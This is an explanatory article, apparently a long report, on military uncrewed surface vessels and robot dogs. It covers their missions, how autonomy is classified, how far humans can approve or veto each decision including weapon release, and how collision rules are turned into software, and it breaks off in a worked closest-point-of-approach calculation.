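# Uncrewed Surface Vessels and Legged Robots in Military Service: Autonomy, Human Oversight and Escalation

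## The vessels, the walking robots and the forces that use them

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with nobody aboard. Official American texts use the term "unmanned". Some USVs are speedboats about seven metres long, and others are ocean-going ships with room for shipping containers. A legged robot is a ground robot that walks. Those in military use almost always have four legs and are technically called quadrupeds, or commonly robot dogs. Navies use USVs to watch stretches of sea, track submarines, carry supplies and attack ships and harbours. Armies use quadrupeds to patrol, scout, carry loads and clear mines, and a few armies are now testing armed ones. In each case, someone is responsible for a machine that is out of sight, connected by radio or satellite, and possibly making some of its own decisions.

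### What the machines do, and why forces want them

The same type of small vessel can do very different jobs. The Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic, is 24 feet (7.3 metres) long and carries 1,000 pounds over more than 1,000 nautical miles, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Military Times, 2026). In June 2026 a Corsair picked up two American soldiers whose helicopter had crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. In July three Corsairs struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas as one-way attack vessels, which carry explosives to a target and do not return.

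The US Navy wants its largest USVs to sail with crewed warships as extra missile magazines or sensor platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). This would spread the fleet's weapons over more ships, so losing any one of them would matter less.

Quadruped robots are useful on ground that wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot cross. The Indian Army's MULE (Multi-Utility Legged Equipment) climbs 45-degree slopes and carries 12 to 15 kilograms of ammunition, rations or fuel to forward posts in Kashmir, according to *Indian Army's Robotic Mules Strengthen Border Surveillance Along J&K Frontiers* (Indian Defense News, 2026). Spot, a quadruped from the American company Boston Dynamics, appeared in Ukraine in 2022 as a mine-clearance tool (Focus.ua, *Армия США получит первых боевых роботов-собак*). Robert Tollast of the Royal United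 Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks quadrupeds are much more likely than humanoid robots to reach the front line. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, reports his view with the caution that quadrupeds' ability to cross a battlefield easily is still theoretical, and that even the latest machine vision struggles on Ukraine's churned-up ground.

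The usual argument for all these machines starts with risk. Rebecca Gassler, then head of the US Navy's robotics purchasing, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that a medium USV can take on missions where more risk is acceptable, while a small crewed frigate takes those that need people aboard (written statement, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). Ukraine came to the same idea out of need. It could not replace the navy that Russia had crippled, so it turned to cheap uncrewed attack boats, according to Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat*. Those boats, along with aerial drones and cruise missiles, have denied Russia the use of most of the Black Sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026).

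Endurance is a good reason to use uncrewed vessels, but not legged robots. The Saildrone Voyager, a small surveillance vessel that relies mainly on wind, can stay at sea for up to 100 days, according to the US Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). A quadruped has to carry its own battery. Focus.ua reports a running time of about two hours for CODiAQ, an armed American model, while iDNES.cz, in *Ještě před pár lety to byla fantazie, teď realita*, reports up to 20 hours for the Indian MULE. The two robots are of broadly similar weight, so the higher figure probably assumes light work.

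Comparing the costs of these machines requires care. A ship without bunks, galleys and life support is cheaper to build. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the 30 medium USVs the US Navy ordered in September 2026 will cost an average of about $40 million each. Warships cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but they do far more. The price gap between civilian and military robots is also wide. The Go2, a popular quadruped from the Chinese company Unitree, launched at $1,600, whereas the American contract for CODiAQ works out at roughly $460,000 per robot, including two weapon payloads for each, training and two years of upkeep.

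USVs do not necessarily relieve a shortage of sailors, because some of the crew's work moves ashore or to another ship. Gassler and Trinque did not cite easing a shortage as a reason for buying USVs, and they told the senators that larger numbers would require their own personnel, training and infrastructure.

### Who steers, and who can stop it

In teleoperation, a person steers the machine continuously over a communications link. The best-known example at sea is Ukraine's Magura attack boats, which The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025) describes as small remotely controlled craft. If the link fails, the boat cannot be steered unless it has another control mode.

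Waypoint autonomy requires less of the operator, who sets the points to visit while the machine finds its own way between them. The contractor Leidos says that Seahawk, a ship it made for the US Navy, did this without GPS in testing and stayed on course when the signal returned, as ExecutiveBiz reported in *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026).

Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. That person may have little to do. In the Navy's 2026 sea trials, each vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, The Vanguard USA reported in *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The ship would sail the same way with nobody watching, so such a run is supervised only if someone at the station is following it and can stop the ship.

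A second set of terms concerns permission:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each action before it happens. A patrol robot finds a gap in a fence, sends a picture and waits for its handler's consent before going through.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts unless a person stops it. A USV turns away from a fishing boat while an operator ashore watches the manoeuvre and can countermand it.
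- **Human out of the loop:** a person can neither approve the action nor stop it. The same USV makes the same turn after its satellite link has dropped.

These terms apply to single actions, so one robot can have a human in the loop for firing and on the loop for walking. The steering mode can also change during a mission. *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a since-cancelled Marine Corps boat that could manoeuvre autonomously or under a pilot's direction. iDNES.cz reports that India's MULE can work on its own or take commands over Wi-Fi or a mobile-phone network from up to ten kilometres away. Both machines can accurately be called "autonomous", but a supervisor can learn very little from that word about what either was doing at a given hour.

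### The main machines in late 2026

Officials and manufacturers also use "deployed" loosely, for a prototype on a test range, a robot on loan to a unit for evaluation, and a ship that a fleet commander can send on ordinary duty. The table below separates these three cases. A prototype is a machine that its developers run mainly to learn whether the technology works. In an operational trial, troops or sailors use a machine on exercises or real tasks to find out what it is good for. Fleet service, or regular service on land, means that an operating command has the machine for everyday work.

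The Navy formally moved Seahawk from an experimental role to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to a Navy photograph caption, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony* (Eshleman, 2026), which still describes the ship as a prototype. Seahawk has since sailed with a carrier strike group. The status of Sea Hunter, its older sister ship, is less clear. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's Surface Development Group One, said in January 2026 that neither ship would remain experimental, as Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported for Military Times, but the April caption mentions only Seahawk.

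A large stock of vessels does not show that a navy has moved beyond experimenting with them. Miller said that the Navy's stock of small USVs grew from four to hundreds during 2025, but in its fact file of August that year the Navy still said it was experimenting with one of the main types, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

CODiAQ (Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped) puts weapons from Skyborne Technologies on the Vision 60, a quadruped from the American firm Ghost Robotics. Skyborne Technologies (2026) announced a "fielding event" for 14 robots, but the money comes from a research, development, test and evaluation contract, and the robots are going to special operations units for evaluation. It is even less clear whether China has fielded armed robots of this kind. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Chinese state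 television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. The broadcast shows that the army has tried the robot, but not that any unit relies on it.

| Machine | Size | Task | Operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant, the "No Manning Required Ship" | Ocean-going ship | Testing equipment and tactics | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Prototype; handover to the Navy planned for fiscal 2026, per Congressional Research Service |
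| Ranger, Nomad and Mariner (Ghost Fleet Overlord) | Ocean-going ships | Testing control software and payloads | US Navy, with contractors | Prototypes |
| Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel | Semi-submersible boat | Carrying supplies | US Marine Corps | Prototype as of August 2025, per US Navy |
| Sea Hunter | About 41 m | Surveillance, help with tracking submarines | US Navy | Operational trial; took part in the RIMPAC 2026 exercise, per ExecutiveBiz |
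| GARC | Small boat | Reconnaissance, trying out payloads | US Navy | Operational trial as of August 2025, per US Navy |
| CODiAQ, on the Vision 60 | About 66 kg, up to 1 m long | Armed work | US special operations units and one foreign ally | Operational trial, per Skyborne Technologies |
| Armed Unitree robot | Quadruped | Accompanying troops | Chinese army | Operational trial at most, per Martina |
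| Spot | Quadruped | Mine clearance | Users in Ukraine | Probably operational trial; in use from 2022, per Focus.ua |
| Seahawk | About 41 m | Surveillance, tracking submarines | US Pacific Fleet | Fleet service since April 2026, per Eshleman |
| Corsair | 7.3 m | Surveillance, rescue, one-way attack | US 5th Fleet | Fleet service since March 2026, per Military Times |
| Magura series | Payload close to Corsair's | Attack | Ukraine | Wartime service, per The Maritime Executive |
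| MULE | About 51 kg | Border surveillance, carrying loads | Indian Army | Regular service; first 100 in June 2024, per Indian Defense News |

In the Indian entry, the first delivery is better supported than what followed. The claim that "hundreds" of MULEs are now used to guard the border comes from unnamed defence sources.

### How the American programme got here

The US Navy began sea trials of Sea Hunter in 2016. In January 2019 the ship sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew, except when people from an escort vessel boarded very briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems, according to Shephard Media's *Leidos to manage US Navy uncrewed surface vessels under $95 million deal*. By then Seahawk was on order. Leidos kept the three-hulled shape but reworked the mechanical and electrical systems to run for months without maintenance or a crew, according to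 The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. It delivered the ship in 2021. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran Ghost Fleet Overlord, which spent about $370 million over three years on four ships and their control software. The project ended in December 2021 and the Navy took over the ships. At the time, the Navy planned to buy two classes, a Large USV and a Medium USV (MUSV), while members of Congress asked whether the engines would survive an ocean crossing and whether the autonomy was mature enough.

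In 2025 the Navy merged the two classes into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. It invited proposals that July and cancelled the programme about eight months later. The replacement, which Military Times covered at its launch in March 2026, is a "marketplace" for MUSVs. Companies bring production-ready designs, the Navy tests the vessels at sea, and those that pass become eligible for production or leasing deals without another competition. Gassler told reporters that the cancelled programme had served one specific mission and quantity, but the fleet now had a wider range of needs. She and Trinque added in their Senate statement that industry had matured enough for the Navy to skip further government-funded prototypes. Defense Daily reported in *Caudle Sees Frustration In Navy MUSV Changes, Previews Containerization Plan* that the Navy's top admiral acknowledged companies' frustration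 with the change. Gassler lost her post in August. A company may now settle much of a vessel's design before the Navy first takes it to sea, which is the larger change for anyone who has to oversee these ships.

### The American units

Several new commands are responsible for the vessels. USV Squadron 1, at Port Hueneme in California, leads the introduction of medium USVs, according to *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (Davidson, 2026). Below squadrons are divisions, whose commanders can be quite junior. In March 2026, one lieutenant relieved another as commander of Division 11, according to the US Navy's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony* (2026). Three more divisions, numbered 31 to 33, got their commanders at Coronado in January 2026 (US Navy, 2026). USV Squadron 7 works on training and tactics for small vessels.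 In the Middle East, the 5th Fleet's Task Force 59 operates the Corsairs, and its Task Group 59.1, which dates from January 2024, focuses on using uncrewed craft alongside specialist operators.

Both uniformed units and contractors run the ships. Leidos won a task order worth up to about $95 million to manage, operate and maintain Sea Hunter, Seahawk and three Overlord ships, according to Shephard Media. Gassler and Trinque said that the Navy was also exploring arrangements under which a contractor would own the vessels as well as operate them. An auditor may therefore have to ask a company who was controlling a ship on a given night.

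## Working out which decisions the machine makes

Examining each decision separately helps show who was controlling a ship or robot at a given time. Seahawk can steer clear of other vessels by itself, but a person sends the waypoints it follows, so calling the whole ship autonomous is only partly accurate.

Engineers and regulators have still tried for almost fifty years to rank machines on a single scale. Three of their scales are worth knowing because people still use their terms and each covers something the others don't.

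### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The oldest scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The original table ran to three pages. Later writers usually print a shorter version, roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
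2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
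10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

Suppose a tanker is crossing ahead of a USV. At level 4 the software recommends a turn to starboard, and at level 5 it waits for the operator to approve the turn. At level 6 it turns after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator objects. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most for oversight, because only the level 6 ship turns if the operator is distracted.

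Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Although this difference does not affect the tanker, it matters a great deal to an investigator who needs to know why the ship turned.

The scale does not measure how hard a task is, so a ship holding a straight course in empty ocean and one navigating a crowded strait could both be at level 7. It also leaves out delays in the communications link. If an operator has thirty seconds to object and the warning takes twenty-five to arrive, at most five seconds remain to respond. Each level describes a single task, so a ship that performs six tasks may need six separate numbers.

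### The IMO's four degrees

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy to check whether its treaties would work for ships with few or no people aboard. Its *Autonomous shipping* sets them out.

| Degree | People aboard | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, ready to take over | Seafarers operate the ship; some functions run automatically and at times unsupervised |
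| Two | Seafarers, able to take over | People at another location operate the ship |
| Three | Nobody | People at another location operate the ship |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself |

Going from degree two to degree three removes the seafarers from the ship but need not change its software. A naval USV has nobody aboard, so only degrees three and four apply, and they divide these vessels coarsely. A boat that someone steers by joystick is clearly degree three. A ship that sails for 26 hours on a single input, as the US Navy required in its 2026 trials, could be degree three because a control station gave the order, or degree four because the software made every turn.

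When the IMO introduced the degrees in 2018, it said that they were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at several of them during a single voyage. A form with space for only one degree cannot describe such a voyage. The scheme is for merchant shipping, so it also does not cover identifying targets or firing weapons.

### ALFUS and its three axes

The third scale takes difficulty into account. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a series of workshops with government laboratories, contractors and military users, and later worked closely with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The results appeared in Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. ALFUS scores a machine on three axes:

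- **Mission complexity** covers matters such as time limits, precision and the need to cooperate with other machines.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, sea state, obstacles and radio interference.
- **Human independence** covers how much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the machine does without people.

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show why three axes are needed. It finishes its cycle without help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its job is simple and its surroundings hardly change.

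Each axis runs from 0 to 10. On the human independence axis, 0 means remote control. Around level 1, a person makes the decisions, supplies waypoints and spends 66 to 95 percent of the time interacting with the machine. Around level 4, a person approves decisions and sets tactical goals, and interaction takes 36 to 65 percent of the time. Around level 7, a person sets only strategic goals, and interaction takes 6 to 35 percent. At level 10, interaction time approaches zero.

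Evaluators reach a score by breaking the mission into subtasks, scoring each subtask on several measures and averaging the results upwards. In one example, a subtask called "move to standoff position" scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1, and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

This calculation divides by the number of measures, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The working group had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total, so two evaluators could agree on everything they observed and still report different scores.

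Combining the three axes into one score loses even more information. Huang and colleagues compare machines that score 5, 5 and 5 on mission, environment and independence with others that score 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6. All total 15, though the second kind does a simple job with little help and the third does a complicated job in easy surroundings. The group generally agreed that a single number was too simple. The axes also overlap, because adversaries count towards mission complexity and enemy fire counts towards environmental complexity.

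The time measure can also mislead anyone overseeing weapons. If a handler spends ten seconds approving one shot during an eight-hour patrol and otherwise leaves the robot alone, the handler has interacted with it for about 0.03 percent of the patrol. By that measure the robot looks almost wholly independent, although a person made its most serious decision. ALFUS has other measures of independence, including the share of planning that people do, but an average can still hide the handler's approval of the shot.

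### The objection to levels, and the reply

The bluntest criticism came in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the US defense secretary independent advice. After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, the task force recommended abandoning the levels.

The task force's main objection was that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator share the work. A machine can be at several levels at once, because it may need a person's approval for one function while it performs another by itself. The division of work may also change between launch, transit and return. The task force found that military programmes had treated the levels as a series of goals, with developers building the functions they thought the next level required, and that the forces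 then needed extra people to do what the machines could not. It also linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire.

Sheridan later explained that his levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) report. Another criticism of such scales, which matters to lawmakers, is that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome. David Kaber of North Carolina State University lists it in his review of the criticisms, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

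The Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon was making too little use of proven functions such as waypoint navigation and automatic return after lost contact, partly because of fear of uncontrolled machines. It assured commanders that there are "no fully autonomous systems", because people supervise every system to some degree. This is true if launching a boat counts as supervision, but that definition covers both a sailor who is watching a screen with a working stop button and one who launched a boat yesterday and may have no way to stop it today.

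Buyers can reasonably reply to the board that without shared terms, they cannot easily compare systems or explain a requirement to the people who approve funding. Huang and colleagues wrote that military users had struggled for years to find a common way of stating how much autonomy they wanted. But those users asked for both simple definitions for decision-makers and a more detailed tool for developers and testers, and a single level meets only the first need.

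Lawyers also need categories of autonomy. According to Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships*, the IMO sorted the provisions of its safety treaties into those that prevented autonomous ships from operating, those that caused no difficulty, those that might need amending or clarifying, and those that did not apply. It could hardly have done this for every possible design. A rule that assumes a master on the bridge, for example, causes no difficulty at degree one but a great deal at degree three. In 2021 the IMO then suggested a code suitable for all four degrees.

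These categories are useful for sorting rules, but they cause trouble when people use them for other purposes. Crossley's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, an article for a ship insurer, reports that some official declarations now include a vessel's "degree of autonomy", which has left operators of ordinary crewed ships unsure what to write. The degrees are also a poor record of what a ship did on a particular voyage, which is usually what a supervisor or auditor needs.

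### Filling in a grid

A better method is to list the decisions and ask who makes each one. Endsley does this in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* with a chart that sets functions such as guidance, object recognition and targeting against their level of autonomy. She notes that the level for a given task can shift over time.

The grid below uses four main entries, which correspond roughly to groups of Sheridan and Verplank's levels:

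- **Human decides:** the machine carries out a person's choice (level 1).
- **Machine proposes:** the machine offers one or more options, and a person must choose or approve (levels 2 to 5).
- **Machine acts under veto:** the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it (level 6, and also cases where a person can interrupt an action already under way).
- **Machine acts alone:** nobody can stop the action in time (levels 7 to 10).

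"Not disclosed" means that the public accounts cited below the table do not settle the point, though the operator may well have told its own auditors. "Inferred" means that those accounts suggest the entry but do not state it. "Choosing the route" means picking the points or general path to follow, so a short detour around a fishing boat counts as avoiding obstacles.

| Decision | Seahawk | Corsair | Vision 60 on unarmed patrol | CODiAQ |
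|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Machine acts under veto | Machine acts under veto | Machine acts under veto (inferred) | Machine acts under veto |
| Avoiding obstacles | Machine acts under veto | Machine acts under veto (inferred) | Machine acts under veto (inferred) | Machine acts under veto (inferred) |
| Choosing the route | Human decides | Human decides | Human decides (inferred) | Not disclosed |
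| Setting the mission | Human decides | Human decides | Human decides | Human decides |
| Identifying objects | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Depends on the equipment added | Machine proposes (inferred) |
| Releasing a weapon | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No weapon carried | Not disclosed |

The Seahawk entries rest on claims by its builder, Leidos, in Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The ship follows commanded waypoints, avoids collisions in line with COLREGs, the international traffic rules for ships, and goes around keep-out zones that someone has marked. It has backup communications links, so an operator should usually be able to intervene. Leidos also mentions "perception", but a ship can perceive an object well enough to avoid it without identifying it as a trawler or a warship. The article does not cover identification or weapons.

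Sailors set the Corsair's objectives and preferred route on a screen, and the software adapts the path, according to SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew Onboard* (2026). It is unclear how far the software may depart from the preferred route. SlashGear says human operators must still guide the boat, although accounts of the June rescue differ on how much they guided it. The article does not say whether software or a person spotted the two soldiers in the water.

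CODiAQ has one operator with a hand controller, while the robot handles its own movement and navigation, according to *Від розвідки до вогню*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. The robot's optical unit detects targets in real time and calculates the ballistics for a shot. The machine therefore does much of the aiming, but the article does not explain who confirms the target or pulls the trigger. The robot's full name begins with "Controller Operated", and its government programme manager has stressed operator control. Both suggest that a person fires, but neither describes the step that person has to take.

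The Vision 60 column is the least certain. CODiAQ is a Vision 60 with extra equipment, so the two robots probably walk much the same way. A unit can choose the patrol route by steering the robot or by saving a path for it. CODiAQ detects targets with its added optical unit, so other Vision 60s may not be able to do so. An auditor has to ask what equipment each base has added.

Most of the firm entries are in the upper rows, because manufacturers readily explain how a machine gets around but say much less about how it identifies things and who releases its weapons. Even the veto is partly an assumption, since the accounts mention communications links and hand controllers but not how quickly an operator can stop the machine or whether anyone has tested this.

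On a one-way attack vessel, the top and bottom rows can cover the same decision. A Corsair carrying explosives is itself the weapon, so steering it into a quay is an attack. If an operator sets the final waypoint on the quay and the boat navigates there by itself, choosing that waypoint may be the last decision a human makes about the attack. A supervisor who records that choice as "navigation" will overlook the most important entry in the grid.

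One grid is rarely enough for a whole mission. The Defense Science Board recommended setting out the division of work for each phase and each level of command, from the vehicle operator through the team leader to the mission commander. Each "human decides" entry should therefore specify that person's role. A second grid should cover lost contact, when the operator cannot veto the machine's actions and every "acts under veto" entry becomes "acts alone". It makes sense to fill in this grid before the machine leaves.

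### What "fully autonomous" usually covers

In 2026 the US Navy completed what Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes as a record eight-day "fully autonomous" mission with the T38 Devil Ray, an 11.5-metre USV made by the American company MARTAC. With nobody aboard and no escort, the boat travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for a long period, collected data and returned to port. It deliberately ran on one engine for two days and, according to MARTAC, still held its position.

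This is good evidence of endurance and automatic navigation. On the grid, it covers moving and probably avoiding obstacles. People chose the mission and presumably the station, and Shephard does not report whether software identified anything in the data. The boat can communicate by satellite and mobile-phone networks, so operators may have been in touch throughout, but Shephard does not report how often they intervened. Shephard mentions waves of up to three metres but not how much traffic the boat met, which matters more for judging collision avoidance.

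The same article quotes a MARTAC executive who says that the Devil Ray can launch torpedoes and has done so before. The executive did not say who gave the order for those launches, and the eight-day mission did not involve a torpedo, so nothing in the article shows that the boat finds and fires on targets by itself.

"Fully autonomous" in an announcement of this kind is often accurate for the first rows of the grid and silent about the rest. A supervisor, auditor or legislator can find out what it covers by asking:

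- Which rows of the grid does the claim cover, and which did nobody test?
- Who chose the destination and the waypoints, and how far could the software depart from them?
- How many times did a person send a command after launch, and for what reason? The control station's log should show this better than a press release.
- Could a person have stopped the machine at every stage, and how long would the command have taken to arrive?
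- What traffic, weather, obstacles and jamming did the machine encounter?
- When the machine detects an object, does it only avoid it, show it to a person, give it a label, or act on the label?
- If it carries a weapon, what exactly must a person do before the weapon fires? If the vessel itself is the weapon, when is the last moment at which someone can turn it away?
- Which of these answers would change after a software update, or if an operator picked a different setting from a menu?

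## Running and steering a ship with nobody aboard

On a crewed ship, people on the bridge keep watch and steer, while engineers below keep the machinery running. On a USV, software does most of the bridge work, usually with a remote operator who can step in. Nobody can take over the engineers' work in the same way, because a person ashore cannot replace a leaking pump in mid-ocean.

### The navigation loop

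A USV under way repeatedly senses what is around it, tracks each object, predicts where the objects will go, chooses a manoeuvre and steers. The cycle can be very short. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, simulated a ship that recalculated its course and speed ten times a second.

Radar measures the distance and direction of objects in darkness and in most fog, but it gives little idea of what they are. It can also miss small boats and floating objects altogether. Rule 6 of the COLREGs, reprinted in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), requires a vessel with working radar to allow for this when it sets its speed. Cameras can distinguish a trawler from a tanker, given enough light and clear air. The third common source is AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity,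 position, course and speed. Software can use AIS data easily, but many small boats do not carry a transmitter, crews can switch theirs off, and someone can broadcast a false position.

The software then has to work out which readings come from the same object. Suppose radar shows an echo two miles ahead, and an AIS message puts a trawler a few hundred metres to the left of it. This could be one trawler with an imprecise position, or a trawler and a second boat that is not transmitting. If the software wrongly merges the two readings, it loses the second boat. Once it has a list of contacts, it follows each one from reading to reading and estimates its course and speed. The first estimates are rough because it takes several positions to show how a vessel is moving.

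The simplest prediction is that every vessel will keep its present course and speed. The software uses this to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance its own vessel and another will reach, and the time until they reach it. Patil and colleagues use both numbers to make their planner react only to vessels that will soon come too close. They allow for imperfect sensors by treating the other vessel as larger than it is and its velocity as a range of possible values. This rules out more courses but leaves a margin for error.

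Other planners also predict how the other vessel will react. In one head-on encounter in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), each vessel's planner chose a course that did half of the avoiding and predicted that the other vessel would do the rest. All ten head-on and ten crossing encounters ended without a collision or a broken rule. The method suits encounters where both vessels' predictions match, but a vessel may not do its half, for example if it is a fishing boat whose skipper has fallen asleep.

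Patil and colleagues' planner chooses the safe velocity closest to the one the ship would keep on an empty sea. It rules out any velocity that would lead to a collision, pass another vessel on the wrong side or run the ship aground. The planner represents shallow water as circles, using several to cover each irregular shoal. In two examples, the circles closed off at least 30 percent extra water, and a finer grid reduced this excess to about a quarter. The excess matters little in the open sea but could block a narrow channel. If no safe velocity remains, the ship stops, as Rule 8 permits, but another vessel can still hit it.

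Finally, an autopilot turns the chosen velocity into rudder and throttle commands. Large ships respond slowly. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, model a 305-metre ship that can change its speed by at most 0.0127 metres per second every second, so it would need about four minutes to slow by six knots. A small USV reacts much faster, but its software still has to allow for the slow response of a tanker ahead. The loop then starts again, using new readings to check whether the manoeuvre is working.

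### The traffic rules at sea

When two vessels in sight of each other risk colliding, the COLREGs usually require one of them, the give-way vessel, to keep clear. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be. The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Ships, which the IMO adopted in 2026, requires autonomous ships to follow these rules, as Lercher and colleagues note.

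The COLREGs were written for trained sailors and leave much to their judgement. The table lists the main duties and what a programmer has to decide before software can carry them out.

| Rule | Duty | What a programmer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Responsibility | Follow the rules and ordinary good practice, but depart from the rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger | When a danger counts as immediate |
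| 5, Look-out | Keep watch at all times by sight, hearing and all other suitable means | Which sensors are enough, and what to do when one fails |
| 8, Avoiding action | Act positively and in ample time, and pass at a safe distance | How many minutes are ample and how many metres are safe |
| 13, Overtaking | A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam keeps clear | How to treat a contact near that boundary |
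| 14, Head-on | Both power-driven vessels turn to starboard | How nearly opposite the two courses must be |
| 15, Crossing | The power-driven vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear, and avoids crossing ahead if it can | Whether the other vessel is power-driven |
| 16, Give-way vessel | Take early and substantial action | How large a change is substantial |
| 17, Stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed; may act once the other is clearly failing to give way; must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone | When the failure has become clear |

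Rule 14 sets no angle for deciding when an encounter is head-on, so researchers have picked their own, and Patil and colleagues mention limits of both 5 and 15 degrees. If two ships are ten degrees off exactly opposite courses, a program with the wider limit treats the encounter as head-on, so both ships should turn, while a program with the narrower limit treats it as a crossing, so one should hold its course. The rule requires a vessel in any doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, so the programmer must also decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

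The other vessel's type can also change which vessel must give way. Suppose a boat approaches from a USV's port side. If it is an ordinary motor vessel, Rule 15 makes the USV the stand-on vessel. If it is a trawler with its nets out, Rule 18 normally requires the USV to keep clear. A USV that detects the boat but does not recognise the nets may hold its course when it should turn.

The roles change again in fog, because the rules on overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters apply only when one vessel can be seen from the other. When a ship in fog detects another by radar alone, Rule 19 requires it to take avoiding action if there is a risk of collision, and neither ship has the stand-on role. The software must therefore assess visibility before it can select the right rules. The COLREGs do not mention cameras, so it is arguable whether a ship is "in sight" when only a camera has detected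 it.

"Good seamanship" is harder to program than any of these thresholds because nobody has a complete list of what it requires. An experienced officer might give a yacht race extra room, or slow down near a harbour mouth because a ferry usually leaves at that hour. Engineers can program both habits once someone mentions them, but Rule 2 also requires whatever precautions the special circumstances of the case demand, including in situations no engineer thought of. The same rule leaves the owner, master and crew answerable for neglect, so an owner who takes the crew off a ship is still responsible for how it behaves.

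A "proper look-out" is difficult for a similar reason. Engineers can measure how often a camera detects a buoy at one mile, but Rule 5 requires a full appraisal of the situation, including by hearing. A sailor on watch may also notice things nobody told them to look for, such as a person waving from a drifting boat. A USV needs microphones to pick up another ship's fog signal and software to interpret it.

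Some researchers have tried to turn the vague words into numbers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system that combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability into a recommendation, such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", and gives a confidence level. A supervisor can read this easily, but someone still had to choose the numbers behind each label, and an auditor should ask who chose them.

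Human crews are not a perfect standard either. The same review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. A USV therefore cannot rely on other vessels to give way. Rule 17 allows a stand-on vessel to act when the other vessel fails to give way, and somewhat earlier than the previous rule did (U.S. Coast Guard, 1973). The rule is awkward to program because a USV that acts too soon may turn just as the other vessel makes a late turn, while one that waits too long may run out of room.

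### Working out a closest point of approach

Suppose a USV is heading north at 12 knots. Another motor vessel is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, heading west at 9 knots. Let p be the other vessel's position relative to the USV, and v its velocity relative to the USV. With the eastward figure first and the northward figure second:

p = (3, 4)

v = (−9, 0) − (0, 12) = (−9, −12)

The time to CPA is −p·v ÷ |v|². The top half multiplies the matching figures and adds them, and the bottom half is the relative speed squared:

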